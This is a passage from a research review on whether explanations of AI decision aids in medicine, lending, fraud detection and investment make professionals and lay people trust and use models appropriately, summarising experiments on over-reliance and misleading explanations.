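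Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 13 measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. Three of the five positive results cannot show whether explanations help clinicians use a model that is sometimes wrong. They come from the two studies that gave only correct advice and from the chest X-ray experiment, which had no group without explanations.

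The review also counts three studies as showing that explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong. In two of them, the antidepressant and chest X-ray experiments, accuracy with wrong advice did not differ significantly between the relevant groups, so the review overstates the evidence of harm. In two other studies, explanations of incorrect advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust in the AI.

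Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Ten of those 57 reported miscalibrated trust or other negative effects, mostly over-reliance and related biases. This isn't good evidence that over-reliance is rare, because only six of the 57 used measures that compared trust or reliance with how good the AI was. Forty-one used self-reports and 17 observed behaviour (some used more than one method). A study that only asks clinicians whether they trust an AI can't detect that they are following its mistakes.

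Explanations and displays of uncertainty had mixed effects in the same review. Of 53 studies that examined them, 38 reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved diagnosis, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. The groups overlap because a study could find one format helpful and another harmful.

Explanations helped more clearly in at least one study of clinicians, described by Strong and colleagues, which varied whether the advice was correct. They improved a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. As with the loan officers' decisions, a combined score can rise because people accept more good advice, even if they get no better at rejecting bad advice.

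### Would inherently interpretable models do better?

These results are mainly evidence against post-hoc explanations and imitations of them. The brain-tumour heatmaps came from a separate method applied to a black box, the intensive-care doctors saw a list of important features, and researchers made up the explanations in the antidepressant and chest X-ray experiments. None of the clinicians in these experiments could follow a model's computation from input to output.

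An inherently interpretable model might have made the bias in Jabbour's trial much easier to see. If a model added points for being over 80, a clinician could read that term instead of inferring it from highlighted bones. Doctors spotted the asthma term in the pneumonia model this way, but they were examining the model before use, not treating patients one after another. Lay people pricing apartments were also worse at correcting a model's large mistakes when they could see its formula.

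There is some evidence that explanations closer to clinical reasoning work better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations based on examples or concepts were associated with better results on both subjective and objective measures. Feature attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. However, Ud Din and colleagues call this research "methodologically fragile".

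The melanoma model described earlier allowed a fairer test, because its diagnosis did depend on the clinical criteria it displayed. But seeing the criteria did not make clinicians less likely to agree with wrong advice. A better test would show clinicians the same right and wrong predictions with and without the model's real reasoning, in random order, and include errors that the reasoning could reveal.

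## Do people who decide on loans trust and use explanations?

Lenders have used readable models for decades. With a scorecard like the one described earlier, a bank can tell an applicant that it rejected them because a missed payment took 40 points off their score. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. A bank that uses a neural network has to get those reasons from a post-hoc explanation, which may not be faithful.

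The European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. An amendment postponed the Act's requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, note that the UK Financial Conduct Authority's rules don't directly address explaining AI. The regulator's general rules do require firms to give customers the information they need to make an informed decision and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications work.

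Lenders may not lose much accuracy by choosing a readable model. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared a points-based scorecard with a small neural network, both built from the records of 1,000 people in Germany. Each model would rank a good borrower above a bad one about 80% of the time. A larger network with more data might have done better than a scorecard.

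The reasons given for refusing a loan are meant for the applicant. They could also help the loan officer decide, but nearly all the evidence on that comes from people who aren't professional lenders.

### Choosing not to look

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had online workers, not professionals, act as loan officers for a private US lender. The study's public plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), set a target of 2,500 participants for the main experiment. Participants read about two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or treat the two equally. The borrowers and the $10,000 loans were real, and if Chan randomly selected a participant, that person's answers decided what the lender did.

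Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 only if the loan was repaid. Some explanations only described in general terms how a neural network predicts risk, while others added feature attributions from a popular method called SHAP. SHAP credits each input with the average change it makes to the prediction when added to different combinations of the other inputs. Some attributions covered only financial facts, and others showed that the borrower's race and gender had raised the predicted risk.

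According to Altiorem's summary of *Preference for explainable AI*, people who saw that race and gender had counted against a borrower were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. The summary calls this a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most people therefore seem to have followed the AI even after learning about the bias.

Doubts about the model's accuracy didn't explain why people overrode it, since the result was the same after controlling for their beliefs about accuracy. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, a model can fulfil one contract, to predict repayment, while breaking another, to treat applicants equally. If a study had measured only repayments, these overrides would have counted as under-reliance.

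In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the ratings, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

The difference between the two groups almost vanished when Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when Chan described the explanations as purely financial. So people weren't avoiding the explanations just to save themselves some reading. Chan concludes the behaviour is consistent with wilful ignorance. People who haven't seen the bias can take the profitable advice without having to think of themselves as discriminating.

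Other participants did not treat ignorance as an excuse for accepting biased recommendations. When Chan let them reduce the earnings of people with the repayment bonus who had accepted such recommendations, they took away an average of 13.3%. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had influenced the rating.

It is unclear how far this applies to banks. A loan officer's pay may depend on much more than a dollar, which could strengthen the temptation not to look, but managers and regulators may also check the officer's decisions. The bias would usually be less obvious too. US law bars lenders from using race or sex in credit decisions, so a biased model is more likely to rely on something correlated with them, such as a postcode. An accurate explanation would list the postcode, and the officer might see nothing wrong with it.

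### Undervaluing useful explanations

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict between fairness and profit, and people still undervalued explanations. Participants were shown a borrower whom the AI had rated high-risk and predicted whether that person had repaid a loan. They could buy an explanation that would tell them whether the rating was due to a two-year gap in employment. To measure how much they valued the explanation, Chan asked for the most they would pay and then set the price at random. They bought the explanation only if the price was no higher than their limit. Because the limit didn't affect the price, they had no reason to understate their limit.

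Participants then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because only the explanation could show whether the gap had caused the rating. If it had, participants could now discount the rating, since the borrower had a good reason for the gap. Otherwise, the reason was irrelevant and the rating stood.

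But the amount people were willing to pay fell by 25.6%, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough about the gap. When a short tutorial explained the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7% instead.

This mistake could be costly for a bank, where loan officers often know things about applicants that the model doesn't. An explanation can show them whether the model's rating depends on something they know more about, but they won't bother to read it unless they realise this.

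### Knowledge of lending

In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) had non-experts use a simulator to invest in peer-to-peer loans, which individuals make to one another online, with advice from an AI assistant. Some participants also had access to knowledge that expert decision makers had identified. These participants trusted the assistant less, and relied on it less when it was wrong.

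People relied less on wrong advice, as we would expect if the knowledge helped them judge the AI, but their investments did no better overall. Either the improvement was too small to affect the results, or people lost as much in other ways, for instance by rejecting some good advice.

Dikmen's doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants. It reports that domain knowledge did improve performance but had only a limited effect on how people saw the AI. Both accounts report reduced reliance on wrong advice, so that is the safer finding.

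### Explanations that repeat the prediction

In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) tested predicted gains and losses as a form of explanation that lenders might find natural. They had 121 lay people decide on twelve applications for peer-to-peer loans. The AI's recommendation was right for eight and wrong for four. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw how important each of six facts, such as income and credit score, was to the model. A third saw the predicted financial outcome of each choice.

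| Explanation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Importance of each fact | 81.6% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Predicted outcomes | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |

(The first two figures for right advice follow from the other columns.)

People who saw predicted outcomes followed wrong advice about nine percentage points more often than people without an explanation, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). They also followed right advice four points more often. Right recommendations were twice as common as wrong ones, so the two differences roughly cancelled out and accuracy was about the same. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have been right 66.7% of the time, so people's own judgement added nothing on average.

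Neither explanation helped people much in finding the errors. The importance scores described the model as a whole, so they were the same for every application. The predicted outcomes were the model's own forecasts, expressed in dollars. If the model wrongly predicted that a borrower would default, it would also wrongly predict a loss.

Seeing a predicted loss may still have made people more likely to follow a recommendation. They followed 80.6% of the recommendations that came with one, compared with 70.7% when there was no explanation (p = 0.08). Jakubik and colleagues had expected this because people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Participants had little money at stake, since the bonus for twelve correct decisions was only 48 cents.

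### Comparing styles of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation. They divided 288 lay people into six groups, and each person decided on eight loan applications. One group had no AI. The other five saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy in earlier tests (83%). Four of those groups also saw an explanation:

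- three similar past applications
- a chart of SHAP attributions
- an if-then rule
- three counterfactual versions of the application

Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but its effect was not significant at the strict threshold of 0.01 they had set in advance (p = 0.035). The effect of counterfactuals was closer to the threshold but also not significant (p = 0.015).

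The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect. People's odds of agreeing with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. But confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI was right in these cases. Cau and Spano had deliberately included extra errors, and the AI was right about two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones. People had practised on eight applications with the same pattern and learned the right answers, but eight examples gave them very little chance to notice it.

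Counterfactuals looked more promising when Cau and Spano analyzed right and wrong AI advice separately. When the AI was wrong, counterfactuals appear to have multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4, probably compared with having no AI. When it was right, the estimated effect was close to zero, which suggests that counterfactuals did little harm, although Cau and Spano suggest they can confuse people in these cases. Counterfactuals may therefore have helped people resist bad advice without making them reject good advice. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and each group had only about 48 people, so the result needs repeating.

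People also found counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), which covered loan applications and targeted advertising, found that counterfactuals were unpopular with users. A lender that chooses explanations by asking people which they like might therefore discard the most useful kind.

Interactive explanations raise the same problem. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports average trust of 4.22 out of 5 with interactive explanations of loan recommendations and 2.98 with none. But the study had 15 participants in four groups and measured trust only by questionnaire. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) also looked at behaviour, comparing conversational and dashboard explanations as 306 people decided on loan applications.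 Participants relied more on the AI, with clear patterns of over-reliance.

### Lenders at work

Very few studies have observed practising lenders, and even fewer have varied the explanations they receive. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, did both in a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the company's evaluators had about applicants, whether the evaluators worked with a machine-learning model, and whether the model provided explanations.

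When the evaluators had both the explanations and a large amount of information, they reduced defaults significantly below the level the model achieved alone, and gender gaps narrowed. With only one of the two, they did not improve on the model's decisions. Lu and Zhang conclude that the combination made evaluators rethink and connect newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked, and that some of these connections could correct the model's mistakes.

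The result fits Chan's second experiment, in which an explanation was worth more to people who had something of their own to combine it with. It also shows that extra information doesn't always distract people from a model's mistakes, although the formula seems to have distracted those pricing apartments. Evaluators who assess borrowers every day may know how to use the extra information. But the result comes from one company, and we can't tell from lower defaults whether the evaluators trusted the model more.

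Other research with working lenders addresses different questions. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a field experiment with lenders who used a machine-learning credit model, but studied the lenders' discretion, not explanations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues examine what loan officers contribute when they decide on small-business loans with an AI. Another field experiment, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), encouraged loan evaluators to disagree with the algorithm.

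### Can applicants spot a wrong decision?

Applicants could also use explanations to catch errors, which is easier to study because participants don't need to be experts. Belton and colleagues tested this with 8,860 UK adults, who imagined that they were applying for credit. Each judged five decisions made with the help of an algorithm and earned money for correctly accepting or challenging them.

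Two of the decisions were right. In the third, the algorithm had refused someone because of a debt-collection account that did not exist. In the fourth, it had refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collection in the past two years. In the last, it had ignored an income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm and compared the applicant with the average past applicant. The second listed only the factors the algorithm considered, how important each was, and whether it made approval more or less likely. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows how many people challenged each wrong decision, and how many felt confident that they could.

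| Explanation | Wrong data | Relied on one factor | Ignored income | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors considered | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combination | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combination and exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Whichever explanation they saw, more than nine in ten people noticed the wrong data. This is encouraging for laws that require lenders to give reasons, since refused applicants usually know whether they have a debt-collection account. But the more people learned about how the algorithm worked, the less often they challenged its faulty reasoning, even though they felt more confident that they could.

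The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether people saw the rule. Showing it reduced the share who challenged the refusal based on one factor from 71% to 59%. The algorithm was a small decision tree, so the rule accurately described an inherently interpretable model, but seeing it still made people worse at catching errors. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the rule was good.

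That may not fully explain the other differences. In the case of the ignored income, only people who saw all the available data could compare that income with the average. They may have challenged the decision more often because the comparison made the income stand out, not because they knew less about the algorithm.

Not everyone who accepted the last two refusals was necessarily mistaken, either. Belton and colleagues classed those refusals as wrong because their own simplified predictions were that the applicants would keep up their payments. A real lender might reasonably refuse someone with recent debt-collection accounts, however high their income. And because every group received some explanation, the experiment can't show whether any of the four was better than no explanation.

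## Do fraud, investment and audit analysts trust interpretable models more?

Banks and investment firms also employ analysts to judge the results of models that flag suspicious payments, rate investments and check records. These analysts often say they need explanations, but much less is known about how they use them. In the most realistic experiment, explanations did not make fraud analysts significantly more accurate than the model's score alone did. The experiments used post-hoc explanations of black boxes, so they are only indirect evidence about inherently interpretable models.

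### What finance professionals say

CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), from the global association of investment professionals, argues that opaque models are difficult to trust and that different jobs need different explanations. Traders and portfolio managers need quick visual summaries of what drove a result. Risk managers need scenario analyses and stress tests, and internal auditors need to compare an automated system with the reasoning people would traditionally use. These judgements about what each job requires don't show that an auditor who gets the right explanation trusts the model more, or that the model would deserve that trust.

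The report also warns that users often accept AI outputs without evaluating them critically. In a press release (CFA Institute, 2025), the report's author, Cheryll-Ann Wilson, says that misunderstanding an AI system is worse than being unable to explain it.

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 people who worked in finance or for firms that serve it. Four were analysts, and most of the others managed projects or led organisations. Each person ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and defended the order. The researchers used the rankings to start a discussion and ran no statistics on them, so the study shows how some professionals reason but not how common each view is. They found their first participants through a research network on digital finance, whose members may care about explanations more than most.

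Participants generally said a system had to be accurate and compliant before anyone would consider using it. Ease of understanding then affected whether staff adopted it. But people can want an explanation without expecting to trust the model more. One manager at an AI vendor said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". Another participant, who certifies AI systems, said a customer may need only a one-line reason for a decision, while an auditor tracing that decision through the system needs much more technical detail.

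One developer built a credit-scoring model from unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. Business colleagues couldn't follow the SHAP charts of what drove the scores because they were used to regression coefficients, so the developer rewrote the charts as simple descriptions of how each input affected the score. The developer said the bank later expanded its credit-card base by 40%. The colleagues may have trusted the model because of the new descriptions or because of its results, and we can't tell which from an interview.

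### Students in place of analysts

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether explanations help people spot a model's false alerts, but most participants were students and the tasks were unrelated to fraud.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates each saw descriptions of ten people whom a model had classed as earning over $50,000 a year. They judged whether the model was right about each person, first with only its confidence score and then again with a SHAP explanation. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a further test indicated that the true difference was smaller than five percentage points. But the students, like the neurosurgeons who saw heatmaps last, may have been reluctant to change their answers.

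The second experiment avoided this problem by giving people some cases with SHAP and different cases without it. The 57 participants, mainly graduate and PhD students, judged a model's predictions about pupils' mathematics results. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

The explanations changed what people paid attention to without improving their answers. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values discussed the number of absences, which had a large value, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw none.

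In written reflections on the first experiment, students mentioned the facts of the case most often and the model's confidence score second. Weerts and colleagues find this worrying because such scores often don't match how frequently a model is right.

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) proposes comparing each alert with similar past cases. Fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank found this useful and easy to use. But the evidence that it improves decisions comes from simulated users, so the study doesn't show that the analysts would catch more fraud with it.

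### Fraud analysts at work

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) reports an experiment with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real payments to an online retailer in a system they knew well. In the first stage, they saw only the details and history of each payment. In the second, they also saw the model's fraud score. In the third, they also saw the six inputs that contributed most to the score, according to one of three post-hoc methods. These were SHAP, TreeInterpreter (designed for models made of decision trees) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the fraud model's outputs for similar cases.

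Half of the payments were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 50% of the time.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
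| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score, analysts were 25% faster but 11 percentage points less accurate, and hardly better than someone who approved every payment. The researchers call the drop in accuracy significant, but only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08).

Analysts were more accurate with each of the three kinds of explanation than with the score alone, but none of the differences was significant. Accuracy across the three combined was 58.3%, and a simple comparison with the score alone gives a p-value of about 0.06. Explanations may therefore have undone some of the harm caused by the score. They didn't make analysts significantly faster than the score alone did, and there is no sign that analysts were more accurate with them than with no model.

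A manager might still prefer the faster system. One of Evite and colleagues' participants said that financial-crime investigators have to clear cases within one to three days. But the experiment doesn't show that the model made the analysts faster. The stages came in a fixed order, so the analysts may have become faster through practice. Each stage also used different payments, and some sets may have been harder.

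The retailer's system sends analysts only the payments the model is unsure about, and the score contains little information about these. This may be partly why the score was unhelpful. It might be more useful for a wider mix of payments.

The experiment didn't measure trust, but the analysts did rate each explanation. They rated LIME worse than the other methods for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest with it. They rated TreeInterpreter most positively, although they were least accurate with it. The differences in accuracy between the three methods could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that analysts preferred the explanations that helped them most to find fraud.

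The three methods also often disagreed about which inputs mattered. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their six inputs for the same payment, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about half. An analyst who trusts a score because the listed reasons seem sensible might therefore distrust the same score if the developer had chosen another explanation method, even though that choice has no effect on how reliable the model is.

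In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), three professional fraud analysts reviewed payments with the same three methods. The researchers also planned a comparison with explanations from an ad hoc method, which they expected to be worse. Like the placebo explanations in the antidepressant experiment, this comparison can test whether people respond to the mere presence of an explanation.

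### Concepts for fraud analysts

A list of six influential inputs is not how a fraud analyst would describe a case. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020) presents JOEL, a neural network that predicts whether a payment is fraudulent and which fraud concepts apply to it, such as "suspicious delivery". JOEL is the closest counterpart in finance to the melanoma model that displayed dermatologists' criteria.

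Few firms have payments labelled with concepts, so JOEL's developers began with labels they had generated automatically, which contained errors. Given one payment with a concept and one without, the best version of JOEL ranked them correctly about 84% of the time on average, though it did worse on "suspicious delivery". The test labels came from the same automatic process, so the 84% measures how well JOEL reproduced those labels, and an analyst might disagree with many of them.

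Later work tried to improve the labels. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021) explores how to combine automatic labels with more accurate ones. *DiConStruct* (2024) checked its explanations against fraud analysts' concept labels for 2,643 payments, which is a better test of whether the displayed concepts are correct.

Analysts helped to judge the model in these evaluations, but nobody measured how it affected them. The results don't show whether an analyst who sees "suspicious delivery" trusts the model more, catches more fraud or notices when the concept is wrong. The melanoma researchers did measure such effects, and found that trust rose while accuracy hardly changed. Fraud analysts could respond the same way, but they review many uncertain payments quickly and may have less time to check each concept.

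### Investment advice with and without reasons

Finance professionals sometimes follow a model's ratings without an explanation. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large German savings bank, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten personal loans as investments, before and after seeing a neural network's risk ratings. They received no explanation, but their ratings moved significantly closer to the model's, ending an average of 0.93 steps away on a seven-step scale. The bankers' final recommendations were not significantly less accurate than the model's. The study didn't test explanations, so it can't show whether they would have made the bankers rely on the model more, or more wisely.

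The bank's customers then received advice on some of these loans. They followed it more closely when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to emotional trust in the banker, because they found no evidence that customers thought the banker had improved the advice.

Explanations can also reduce reliance on a good model. In the first of two studies in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 lay people played an investment game for real money. They decided whether to invest 10 units with a borrower after seeing ten of the borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Investors ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and none otherwise. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and about half also saw coloured bars, produced with LIME, showing how each trait had affected it.

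People made the more profitable choice 63.1% of the time when they saw only the model's predictions, but 57.5% of the time when they also saw explanations. The explanations made their choices worse without lowering their opinion of the model. When the researchers paid them for good guesses about its accuracy, the average guess was 71.8% with explanations and 70.6% without. Both averages were close to the true figure, which was 69.8% according to the supplement, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*.

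Most of the damage came from one trait, competitiveness. The bars showed that being highly competitive counted against a borrower, which people already tended to believe. When the model predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who had seen the bars refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who had not. The published accuracy figures imply that the model was right in all of these cases. The model had already accounted for competitiveness, so people who marked the borrower down for it were in effect counting it twice. A credit or investment analyst who reads a list of influential inputs could make the same mistake.

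The effect lasted when people went back to deciding without the model. Those who had seen explanations were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions.

In the second study, 153 property professionals estimated asking prices per square metre for German apartments. They are experts on prices, but not investment analysts. Before and after the main task, they stated how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters each raised or lowered the price. Those who had seen predictions with SHAP values changed these figures by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who had seen only predictions.

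The experts learned selectively from the explanations. When they were confident in a belief and the explanation agreed with it, each additional euro in the SHAP value raised their final figure by about 45 cents. When the explanation contradicted it, the effect was only about 15 cents. For beliefs they were less sure of, agreement made no significant difference. This is a problem for the idea that explanations produce warranted trust in models among experts. An explanation is most valuable when it exposes a mistake by the expert or the model, but confident experts seem to give such explanations the least weight.

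What the experts learned also affected decisions the model had never covered. The explanations covered only Frankfurt and Cologne, where areas with many Green voters had higher prices. The experts later priced an apartment without help in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different market. For an area with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations gave an average price of €3,140, while those who had seen only predictions gave €5,141. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but a bank that monitored reliance only while the model was in use would miss this influence.

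Explanations can also affect whether people abandon a model. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports a web-based game, played for real money, in which people could adopt an AI financial adviser. After the adviser failed, its use fell much less if it had given detailed explanations of its accuracy or of the factors it used. This is helpful if a good adviser was unlucky, but if the adviser had become less reliable, the explanations would have kept people following it for too long.

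### Why is there less evidence than in medicine?

Financial outcomes are slow and noisy, which makes reliance on advice difficult to study. A biopsy can usually settle whether a mole is a melanoma, but a loan may take years to default. Researchers can avoid the delay by using old cases, as Yang and colleagues did with loans that had already matured. Noise is harder to deal with, especially for investments, because returns depend on luck as well as on the quality of the recommendation. A study of portfolio managers would need many decisions to tell whether losses came from over-reliance on bad advice or from bad luck with good advice.

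Financial firms also keep their models and data private. In the fraud experiment, the researchers didn't have permission to change the retailer's model, so they could add post-hoc explanations to it but couldn't replace it with an inherently interpretable one. The analysts also had little time, which limited the number of payments in each stage. With only three analysts and so few payments, the experiment could detect very large effects but not modest ones. Public collections of medical images make it easier to build a new model and show the same cases to over a hundred doctors.

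Finance also has fewer agreed concepts. Dermatologists learn a common list of criteria, even if they apply it differently, but fraud patterns can be specific to one business. The analysts who labelled payments for *DiConStruct* needed to know the common patterns at one online retailer. Another firm might have to draw up its own list and pay its own analysts to label payments, then repeat both steps when fraudsters change their methods.

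## How do misleading explanations create trust that a model does not deserve?

An explanation can make people trust a model that doesn't deserve it, even when nobody intends this. The explanation may misdescribe the model, for instance by leaving out that the model uses race. It may be true but irrelevant to how good the model is. Or it may fit an expert's expectations so well that nobody checks whether it describes the model.

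Researchers can study these problems by keeping the model the same and changing only the explanation. If people then trust the model more with one explanation than with another, the difference can't be due to the model's reliability.

### Explanations that hide a bias

The heatmaps in the trial of deliberately biased models contained clues to the bias, though they gave clinicians little help. An explanation can also hide a bias completely. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 41 law students, who all said they were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, about a model that predicts whether defendants will flee or commit another crime if released on bail. In an earlier survey, the students had picked race and gender as the facts such a model should most clearly leave out, and past jail terms and missed court dates as the most relevant. The researchers' model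 used race and gender and ignored the other two.

Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
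| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 10% and 88% is much too large for that. In their written answers, the students mostly based their decisions on whether race and gender appeared in what they saw.

A hospital or bank could not have caught a false explanation here by checking how often it gave the same answer as the model, because all three explanations agreed with the model more than 97% of the time. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can agree with a model in every case and still mislead people about it. Rudin's reoffending example illustrates the same problem.

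Almost all the law students who read the actual rules rejected the model, which is some of the best evidence for inherently interpretable models. People pricing apartments did worse when they could read the formula, but they had to notice that a reasonable-looking weight made no sense for one odd apartment. The law students only had to spot a word they had already decided shouldn't be there. They might not have objected to a model that used postcodes as a stand-in for race.

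Six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six would have deployed it.

### True details that reveal nothing

An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers. Its only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. Because most candidates pass, the model was 93.7% accurate, which sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% accuracy of predicting that everyone passes.

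The researchers randomly assigned 83 online workers to three groups, and each person judged whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's details, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had supposedly developed the model. The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar past candidates. The statistics, charts and profiles were correct, but they didn't reveal the rule.

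Average trust was 16.8 in the first group and 25.3 in the third. The second group's average of 20.1 did not differ significantly from either. People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They were also more likely to follow it wrongly (89.3% of errors, compared with 75.3%).

The extra information also made the model seem fairer. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated its racial fairness at 3.9 on average, while the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In the first group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender in their written answers, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

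Each group received several pieces of information together, so the experiment can't show which ones raised trust. Correll and colleagues also deliberately left out measures that would have revealed the model's use of race and gender. The result shows the effect of adding irrelevant details while withholding relevant ones, and a fuller explanation might have lowered trust.

Clinicians may be less easily swayed by empty explanations. In the antidepressant experiment, placebo explanations did not make them follow advice more closely. But the placebo was a single uninformative reason, and a screen full of charts might have influenced them more.

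A well-meaning developer could easily produce a display like the third group's, since explanations normally include accuracy figures and similar past cases. Correll and colleagues point out that such displays can mislead people even when no one intends to deceive them.

### Explanations that match what experts expect

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* that experts' knowledge of what a good reason looks like in their field can help mislead them, even though it should also help protect them.

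Researchers showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students heatmaps for models that distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Each heatmap came with a score from 0 to 1 for how faithfully it described the model. They made up both the heatmaps and the scores so they could pair a very high or very low score with a heatmap that highlighted either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant one. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Participants then rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

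The table shows how much the average rating rose with each change to the explanation.

| Change to the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| From implausible to plausible, when faithful | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| From implausible to plausible, when unfaithful | 1.11 | 0 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when plausible | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when implausible | 0.11 | 0.09 |

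The second row is the clearest sign of unwarranted trust. Doctors rated the model more than a point higher when an unfaithful heatmap highlighted the right part of the lung. That shouldn't have mattered, because an unfaithful heatmap is a poor guide to what the model did. One doctor wrote that seeing the heatmap in the right place was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

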